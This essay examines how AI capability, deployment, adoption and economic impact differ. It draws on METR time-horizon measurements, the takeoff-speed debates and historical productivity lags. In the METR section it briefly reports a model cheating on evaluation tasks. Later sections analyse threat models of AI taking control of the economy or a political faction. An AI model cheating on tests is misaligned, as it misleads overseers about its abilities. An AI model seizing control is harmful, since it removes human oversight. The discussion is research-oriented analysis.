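# The Gap Between AI Capability and Its Deployment, Adoption and Impact

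## Capability, deployment, adoption and impact as four separate measures

The gap between AI capability and its use is the difference between what the best AI systems can do in tests and what people and organisations do with them in practice. Most of these systems are large general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Researchers call the most capable models at any given date frontier models. Estimates of the gap differ widely, partly because people often mean different things by "progress in AI".

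*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by people, gives the example of a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, since the computer scientist is predicting what machines will be able to do and the economist is predicting their effect on jobs. The gap was wider in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, but automating all labour also requires people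 to put the machines to use.

Their own remedy is to separate three stages: a capability exists, products and workflows incorporate it, and society changes measurably. The middle stage combines permission to use a system with actual use, but the two often diverge. A laboratory may hold back a model that thousands of firms would buy, and a hospital may license software that none of its doctors open. Four separate measures are therefore better. *Capability* is what the best existing system can do when tested, whether or not anyone outside its developer may use it. *Deployment* means making a system available and permitting it to act, for the public, for selected users or inside its developer. *Adoption* is actual use, measured by breadth (how many people or firms use the system) and depth (how much of their work it does). *Impact* is the change in the world that results from use, such as changes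 in output, prices or employment, new discoveries, or harm.

A hypothetical model finishes training in January. The developer's testers find that it can do things no earlier model could, so capability has risen, though perhaps only a few hundred people know it. In February the developer lets its own engineers write code with the model, which is internal deployment and adoption by a very small group. Paying customers get access in April, with some uses blocked. In June a bank buys ten thousand licences, and a survey would now count it as an adopter. For most of a year its staff use the model for little except polishing emails. Then the bank rebuilds its loan processing around the model, and adoption deepens. If the bank now handles more loans in the same number of working hours, the model has had an impact. A statistician studying the whole banking industry may detect that impact a year later,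 or may not detect it at all if other banks still use the model only for minor tasks.

Real models can sit for a long time at any of these steps. In November 2026 Anthropic's staff were working with three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

*Takeoff* is the usual word for a period in which AI moves rapidly from roughly human level to far greater ability or effect. Sarma and colleagues apply it to capability, defining it as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. But it can also describe a rapid rise in deployment, adoption or impact. A government that opened medicine, law and road transport to AI systems within a single year would cause a takeoff in deployment without any new model. ChatGPT had a takeoff in adoption when it reached 100 million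 users within two months of its launch, although its model could do little more than answer simple questions. One common definition of "transformative AI", a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, describes a takeoff in impact. A claim that takeoff has or hasn't begun is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure.

Deployment is usually measured by access terms, which set out who may use a model, through which product, at what price and with which actions blocked. These terms can be compared but not combined into a single figure. Adoption is usually measured by surveys, which capture how widely AI is used much better than how deeply. Impact is usually measured by productivity, meaning output per hour worked or per unit of all inputs combined, but productivity also changes for many reasons unrelated to AI.

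OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries capture from them. The term is useful, but it covers models that nobody is allowed to use, models that are available but unused, and models that people use to little effect, and these problems need different remedies. The term also comes from a company that would profit if people used AI more.

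### Measuring capability: the time horizon and the capabilities index

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The paper defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts.

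METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its public tracker, sets out the procedure. METR begins with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times it falls back on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks. The model attempts every task six times, with software tools at its disposal, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. One can write the curve as

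p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task in human time, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the chance of success is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 0.8, and it is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model is usually several times faster on tasks it completes. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and was erratic on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. A person who already knows the project may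 need far less time.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes in 2025 and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours that December, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. As of August, the tracker listed no higher value.

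The notice is there because METR has too few hard tasks. To locate h on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and the best models of 2026 were failing very few. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the one for Mythos Preview lay entirely within it, from 8.5 to 55 hours. Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR warning that the noise in the measurement was extreme. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

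METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In late 2026, therefore, models have horizons of at least 16 hours on well-specified software tasks, though nobody can place the upper end precisely, and they perform much worse where no program can check the answer.

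The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people's times shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The source is a pseudonymous blog post, and it leaves open whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

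People disagree much more about what a time horizon implies for ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are contrived and its human sample is small and biased, so the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR concedes much of this. Its tasks involve no interaction with other agents, few penalize mistakes, and all have answers that a program can score.

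Data from inside the laboratories support Witkin's criticism of the level of capability the graph shows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of the company's own research work, gives its agents' success rate in October 2026 as 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This suggests that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of somewhere near two hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a stricter standard of 80% success and gets task lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, where estimates from benchmarks would be 33 and 41 times as long. The exact multiples deserve little weight, because Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure himself and extrapolated the benchmark ones, but a discrepancy this large is hard to attribute to those choices alone. The graph is still useful, although Witkin considers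 it worthless, because a fixed set of tasks can show that this year's models beat last year's and roughly how fast the best models are improving at that kind of work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the other common yardstick, and it doesn't depend on a single suite. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, along with how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. The expected score then follows another S-shaped curve:

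score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

with a for the steepness. Models earn a high C by doing well on benchmarks with a high D. The resulting number is abstract and has no natural zero, so a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, which means that a gap that multiplies on METR's scale merely adds on Epoch's.

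### From a delay to a difference in level

The gap between the best existing model and the model someone uses can be measured in time or in capability. On a chart of capability against date, with one line for each model, the horizontal distance between the lines is the delay in months, and the vertical distance is the difference in capability.

Suppose the best time horizon doubles every d months. A user who is L months behind has today what the best model offered L months ago. Since then the best horizon has doubled L/d times, so the user is behind by a factor of

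2^(L/d)

For d, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives seven months over the period since 2019, with a possible acceleration to four months in 2024. The two values produce very different gaps:

| Delay (L) | Factor behind if d = 7 months | Factor behind if d = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| 24 months | 10.8 | 64 |

If the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, a firm running a year behind is using a model with a horizon of about five hours if horizons double every seven months, or two hours if they double every four. The same delay therefore leaves the firm further behind in capability when progress is faster. If the doubling time switched from seven months to four, the gap would widen gradually over the following year, from a factor of 3.3 to about 5 after six months and 8 after twelve. To stay at 3.3, the firm would have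 to cut its delay from 12 months to just under seven.

The factors for successive delays multiply. With four-month doubling, if a developer holds back a model for three months, outsiders are behind by a factor of 1.7. A customer who then takes nine months to install it falls behind by a further factor of 4.8, for a total factor of 8, as before. The formula uses only the doubling time, so it doesn't require knowing the horizons themselves, which are poorly known.

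It is uncertain whether d is still shrinking. METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that AI development there had become about twice as fast, though Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on well-specified tests and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The value of d may also differ between kinds of work. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities and found one mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A firm of programmers may therefore be falling behind the frontier faster than a firm of negotiators with the same delay.

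The calculated gap in time horizon between two models can be a poor guide to what users of the older one are missing. Many users don't need the best model. An office that needs its meetings summarised may have had a good enough system for years, so it loses nothing by using a model with an eighth of the time horizon. Another firm may need a model that can complete a week-long job, and one that falls even slightly short would be of no use to it.

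The same proportional increase in time horizon does not always represent the same increase in task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This affects the past trend more than the current one, since frontier models passed that range some time ago.

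A time horizon doesn't measure economic value, so a horizon eight times as long doesn't yield eight times as many loans, contracts or cured patients. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, acknowledged that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how the rise in capability corresponded to real-world impact. The formula also leaves out depth of use. For two people with the same ChatGPT subscription, L is zero and the factor is 1, yet OpenAI finds that its typical power user consumes seven times as much computing power as its typical user.

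## The dispute over whether economic growth would give early warning, 2018 to 2023

Before METR published its time horizons in 2025, people who argued about the speed of takeoff often measured it by world economic output. That choice mattered because growth might not give early warning. If AI speeds up growth years before it becomes dangerous, anyone who reads economic statistics can see the danger coming, and governments have time to act. But the statistics will look normal until governments can do little about the danger if growth speeds up late.

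Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected economic growth to speed up early. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy grows at about 3% and doubles roughly every 24 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the biggest boom in history. The label can mislead readers of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where, as AI Impacts notes, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

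Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy. He argued that investors have a strong motive to make this happen. If a company can raise some sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would have paid for a system that could transform the world and earn enormous profits in the meantime. He also reasoned that because current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast, AI in between should take an intermediate time.

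The argument holds only if usefulness rises about as smoothly as capability and the economy absorbs each improvement before a much better one arrives. History gives it some support. Christiano's test roughly means that no doubling of world output is more than four times as fast as the one before. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed estimates of past world output in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Between 1100 and 1913 each doubling was two to three times as fast as the one before, and since then none has been even twice as fast. The likely exception is the invention of agriculture, when the ratio may have exceeded four. This weakens Christiano's case, because his opponents think AI is a change of that size.

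Smooth progress in AI can also produce a sudden jump in total output, as the forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out, because AI begins as a tiny part of the economy. Suppose the part driven by AI grows by the same factor every year and everything else grows at 3%. Annual growth in total output then looks like this:

| Year | AI part triples every year | AI part quadruples every year |
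|---|---|---|
| Four years before the first doubling year | 6% | 4% |
| Three years before | 10% | 5% |
| Two years before | 23% | 12% |
| One year before | 52% | 36% |
| First doubling year | 100% | 100% |
| Total growth over the four years before | 119% | 67% |

AI grows steadily in both economies, but only the one in which AI output triples passes Christiano's test. The economy that fails still has a year of 12% growth and a year of 36% growth before output doubles, and that growth would be hard to miss. A takeoff can therefore be "fast" by Christiano's definition and still give a year or two of warning.

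### Yudkowsky's reply: most of the economy needs permission

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the growth figures might give no warning at all. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and treats Christiano as Hanson's successor. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) resumed it in an online chat that they later published. Yudkowsky's central forecast was that world growth would stay at around 5% a year and then everyone would die.

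Yudkowsky argued that technology is no longer the main limit on growth in most industries. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. Perfect translation software would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because few of them are language barriers. Governments could already raise output enormously by opening borders and letting people build houses, but they refuse to, and he expected them to treat houses built by AI the same way. In his hypothetical example, a company has technology that can both drive a car properly and end the world, and the world ends a few years before the car would have been approved. On this view, AI stays out of most of the economy until it is powerful enough to bypass institutions.

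Christiano replied that people could still build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He could believe that some jurisdictions would refuse, but not that the whole world would. He also argued that AI did not have to reach every workplace to show up in the figures. Google alone was about 1% of the US economy, he said, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10 or 20%.

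Regulation alone doesn't explain why Yudkowsky expected little change in economic growth before a catastrophe. If AI became gradually better at getting around institutions, growth would rise gradually too. His prediction also requires a threshold beyond which AI progress suddenly accelerates. He argued for one separately, comparing AI that can improve itself to a nuclear pile. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies down, but at 1.001 it grows without limit. Christiano found a similar jump in AI implausible. He expected AI to double the speed of AI research first, then double it again perhaps six months later, and so on, with each step visible.

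Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then one day became willing. His forecast of a gradual takeoff therefore depends on people using AI as it improves, at least in research.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried and failed to settle the matter with a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would count in Christiano's favour. They found no comparable event that would count in Yudkowsky's favour while there was still time to collect. Ordinary growth is consistent with Yudkowsky's view until the catastrophe and with Christiano's until takeoff begins, so the modest growth since 2023 is weak evidence about which of them was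 right.

Eli Dourado, an economist, drew a milder conclusion from closed sectors in *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023). Yudkowsky expected disaster to follow, while Dourado thought the sectors might simply stay closed. Housing, energy, transport and health make up a large part of the economy, and they are held back mostly by rules and other obstacles that better software doesn't remove. AI might therefore change daily life a great deal, as the internet did, without much effect on productivity.

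How much a closed sector holds back total growth depends on its size and on how fast the rest can grow. If half of world output does not grow, the other half has to triple for the total to double. To do that in four years, the open half would have to grow about 32% a year, compared with 19% if everything grew together. In practice it would have to grow even faster, because the goods that AI makes cheap also shrink as a share of spending. Dourado's argument is therefore strong against a moderate boom but weaker against the kind of AI that Christiano had in mind, which could multiply the output of the open sectors many times. The argument also assumes that the rules would survive pressure to change them once the gains in the open sectors are obvious.

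### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Growth could also speed up too late to give early warning even without a sudden jump in AI. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) proposed watching for the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, each after its own delay, and he saw no reason for them to arrive together.

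One can put the disagreement into a formula. Let T be the number of years between AI that could speed up the world economy and AI that could take control of it. Growth responds to the former after a delay L, and the point of no return follows the latter after a delay D. The warning that growth gives, in years, is then

W = T + D − L

Christiano expects T to be several years and L to be short. Kokotajlo thinks W could easily be negative. The skills needed for politics or war might be easier for AI than those needed to run an economy, which would make T negative. L could be long because speeding up the economy requires designing and testing products, building factories, and replacing many workers with AI that costs less than they do. D could be short because one very clever system might become the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day. Governments in a cold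 war might also keep their best AI off the market, which would lengthen L without making the AI any less dangerous.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, and he thinks it was too late by then for anyone else to do much about it. World output was still on its old trend, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. The example shows that power can shift long before growth does. It also suggests that something else may give warning even if growth doesn't, because European conquests had been under way for two centuries by 1700 and people could notice them without output statistics.

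Kokotajlo wanted to replace Christiano's test with more direct signs. By his definition, a takeoff is slower the more it involves small failures to learn from before a catastrophic one, a variety of AI systems, widespread alarm about AI, many competing projects, and a world already changing in strange ways. These are harder to measure than output but closer to what matters for safety. He acknowledged that growth might still speed up well before the point of no return. His argument therefore refutes the claim that growth is a reliable warning sign, but it doesn't show that growth will fail to give warning.

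In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo reported Christiano's answer that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier products, which would reduce L in the formula. Companies could then deploy each system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better system appeared. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but kept his view.

### Davidson's model and the missing delay

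Davidson tried to estimate something like T. His model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, simulates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Both thresholds also require enough computer chips to run the AI in place of every human doing those tasks.

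AI may be able to readily automate a task that nobody has yet automated. Davidson estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion if people deployed it wherever it was profitable. If nobody used it, AI would still have reached the mark, but output would not change.

The model is based on how much more "effective compute" the stronger AI needs for its training. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, the computation a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the largest training run. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. With human investment alone, closing that gap takes about 12 years in the simulation. If AI also takes over tasks in research and the wider economy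 as soon as it can, the time falls to about five years. Across the full range of assumptions, the median is about three years.

The simulation has no delay between developing an AI and deploying it. The definition of "readily" mentions a year, but only to limit how much reorganisation a task may require. Davidson knew about the missing delay and adjusted his personal estimates by eye, partly to allow for it. His median stayed at three years, but he raised the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20.

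The missing delay affects the capability forecast as well as the economic one. In the best-guess case, the drop from 12 years to five comes entirely from deploying AI, so slow deployment in research would slow capability progress. But AI developers can speed up their own research without the whole economy adopting their systems. If they adopt quickly and everyone else adopts slowly, T stays short while L gets longer. With T at three years and D at zero, growth gives a year's warning if it lags by two years and no warning if it lags by three.

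Davidson therefore distinguished the takeoff of capability from the takeoff of impact. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, notes that impact depends much more than capability does on deployment decisions and bottlenecks. Impact could lag for decades if obstacles to deployment were removed one by one, or it could take off faster than capability if more advanced AI were also quicker to adopt. Even with full deployment, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold in his model while physical capital and technology stay fixed, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the materials for a house.

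### Nordhaus's tests and the Takeoff Tracker

Total output is a crude signal, so economists have looked for more specific ones. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed six tests for whether the economy was nearing a "singularity", a point after which improvements in information technology and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. He concluded that it was not near. The Takeoff Tracker, described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, builds on his work, keeping three of the six tests and publishing monthly updates.

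| Nordhaus's test | Treatment in the Takeoff Tracker |
|---|---|
| Capital readily substitutes for labour | Left out: hard to estimate consistently and on time |
| Productivity growth rises | Kept |
| Capital's share of income rises | Kept |
| Capital rises relative to output | Left out: automation could push the ratio either way |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Kept |
| Productivity growth missing from official accounts rises | Left out for now: hard to measure |

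Stanford's researchers added more indicators, including real interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to 12. They estimate how each indicator behaved up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulate the range of values it might have taken since if its underlying level had stayed where it was in 2010. A reading in the top 20% of that range counts as mild evidence of takeoff, one in the top 5% as strong evidence, and one in the bottom 20% as evidence against it.

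As of June 2026 the tracker rated two indicators as strong evidence, three as mild and seven as neutral, and the researchers saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity were all rated neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were already rising before 2019, and because the tracker compares them with their 2010 levels, the continuation of an old trend is enough to produce a strong rating. By chance, two or three of 12 unchanged indicators would fall in the mild or strong range, so five is not many, especially when three of them concern software and computing equipment.

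The three mild ratings are for computing equipment, software and electricity generation, all of which AI uses. Christiano would expect investment in these to come before a boom in output, but Yudkowsky could accept it too, since none of it requires AI to have entered the closed sectors. Real interest rates might rise before output does if savers foresee the takeoff, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and will demand a higher return. Rates should also rise as extra capital becomes more productive, whatever savers expect. The tracker listed rates as elevated but still rated them neutral.

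## Factory electrification and office computers: two earlier delays

Kokotajlo's worry that growth may come too late to warn anyone depends on L, the delay between the arrival of a technology that could speed up the economy and the growth itself. Economists have closely studied this delay for electricity and computers. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Both spread for years before productivity growth rose. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian David (1990) used the history of electric power to explain why computers had not yet made American workers much more productive.

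### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

Until the late 19th century, a typical factory had a single source of power, usually a steam engine or a water wheel. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how this source turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines below. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have flowed better in another order.

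Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electricity. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost.

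The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Without shafts overhead, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, install cranes and skylights, and extend a building without halting production. Factories could also have a single storey and lighter walls. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Engineers therefore knew about the benefit almost two decades before it was visible in figures for manufacturing as a whole:

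| Year | Electric share of factory drive capacity | Annual growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose from a twentieth to more than half, but productivity growth did not rise. Over the next decade, productivity grew about five times as fast. The growth rates are calculated from a productivity index that Devine reproduces.

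The electric share does not distinguish between a motor that turned an old shaft and a motor on every machine. The second arrangement, called unit drive, became common only after the First World War. It required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, in which one motor ran several machines, and few manufacturers would write off equipment that still worked. Machines also had to be adapted to unit drive, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had done this for only 30% of their products. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the real momentum to the years after 1914–1917, when electric utilities' prices fell substantially. Favourable conditions for investment in the 1920s then gave firms an opportunity to build new factories around unit drive.

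Higher wages also contributed to the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers more reason to economise on labour and keep experienced workers. David and Wright still give electricity a central role, because productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups and industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital. A few lucky inventions could not easily explain these patterns, but the patterns don't clearly separate the effect of electricity from that of wages, since both affected nearly every industry at once.

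Two countries can adopt the same technology to the same extent and get very different gains, as Britain and the United States did with factory electrification. Britain built its national grid later than the United States built its regional networks, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, while the American rate exceeded 5% in the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American managers' experience with high wages and to the supply of high-school graduates, whom employers found easier to train. Britain also suffered from an overvalued pound and lost export markets, so the comparison can't show how much each factor mattered.

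### Solow's paradox and the boom of 1995 to 2004

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David answered that Solow was looking for the effect too early, and that someone in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery, and only 3% of American homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach 50%.

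Later figures on computer use supported David's argument. Office and computing machinery provided at most 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, and about 14% in 1990. David and Wright also likened offices' use of personal computers to group drive. Firms added the computers to their existing mainframes, often as little more than terminals, and staff used them to produce better-looking documents and more reports, but the organisation of the work barely changed. Some real benefits, such as airline booking at any hour, did not count as extra output.

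Productivity growth finally rose in the mid-1990s. Output per hour had grown by about 1.5% a year in the first half of the decade but, according to Syverson (2026), grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that information technology accounted for about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s. Their figure includes efficiency gains in making computers, so the share that came from offices and shops using them was smaller.

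The boom lasted about a decade, and by the 2010s growth had fallen back to about 1.5% a year. Growth lasted longer after factory electrification. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by an average of 3.1% a year between 1919 and 1953. However, unit drive was the most common way to drive machines by the end of the 1920s, and many other things raised productivity after that.

### The productivity J-curve

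The way statisticians measure output can also make a technology look less productive than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that firms adopting a general-purpose technology also have to invest heavily in training workers, redesigning procedures and other intangibles. National accounts mostly leave out these investments, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

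A hypothetical firm has 100 workers and no other inputs, and each worker makes one unit of goods a year. The firm then assigns ten workers to reorganisation for three years. In the fourth year, all 100 make goods using the new methods.

| | Before | Each of years 1–3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods made | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Reorganisation work, valued at cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Official productivity | 100/100 = 1.00 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 115/100 = 1.15 |
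| Corrected productivity | 100/100 = 1.00 | (90 + 10)/100 = 1.00 | 115/106 = 1.08 |

During the reorganisation, official productivity falls by 10% because statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not what they produce. Productivity corrected to include that output doesn't fall. Syverson points out that an office block built by the same workers would have counted as output.

In year four the error reverses. The firm now owns 30 units' worth of past reorganisation, which is capital, like a machine. If that capital must earn 20% a year to cover interest and wear, it adds 6 units of input, for a total of 106. Official productivity rises by 28% that year, and corrected productivity by 8%. This second correction affects the productivity of all inputs combined but not output per worker, which is 1.15 in year four, although the earlier undercount exaggerates its growth since year three.

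Reorganisation slows growth across a whole economy only while it takes up a rising share of labour. If the share stays at a tenth, measured productivity remains lower than it should be but grows normally. To take half a percentage point off annual growth, uncounted reorganisation would have to take up roughly another 0.5% of all labour every year, a large increase.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to American investment in research, software and computer hardware. Their corrected measure of total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Because the gap widened, official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years. The later phase, when official figures overstate growth, had therefore not arrived overall by 2017, decades after computers entered offices. The error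 is too small to explain how far growth fell after 2004.

The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because productivity can fall both before a boom and when money is being wasted. If the firm's reorganisation had failed, its official productivity would still have been 0.90 for three years, and the waste would have shown up only in the fourth. Valuing the reorganisation at cost doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because it assumes that the work was worth doing.

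### Goldman Sachs' timetable for AI

In July 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, used the computer era to estimate when AI might raise productivity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). She compared industries and found that computing was a modest drag on productivity for four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years, and the effect peaked in year 12 at about 0.6 percentage points. If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the PC's arrival on the market in 1981, AI would bring significant gains from around 2030 and the largest ones around 2034.

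These dates are uncertain. Twelve years after 1981 is 1993, before national productivity growth picked up. By Peng's own account, the PC boom took 15 years to appear in national data, which would put the equivalent date for AI at 2037. The dates also depend on the choice of starting year. Businesses used mainframes long before 1981, and Intel introduced its first microprocessor in 1971. ChatGPT in 2022 could do little of the work that AI agents can do in 2026, so one could also choose a later starting year for AI. And a four-year drag from 2022 would cover a period when US productivity grew faster than in the 2010s, though AI may have had little to do with that.

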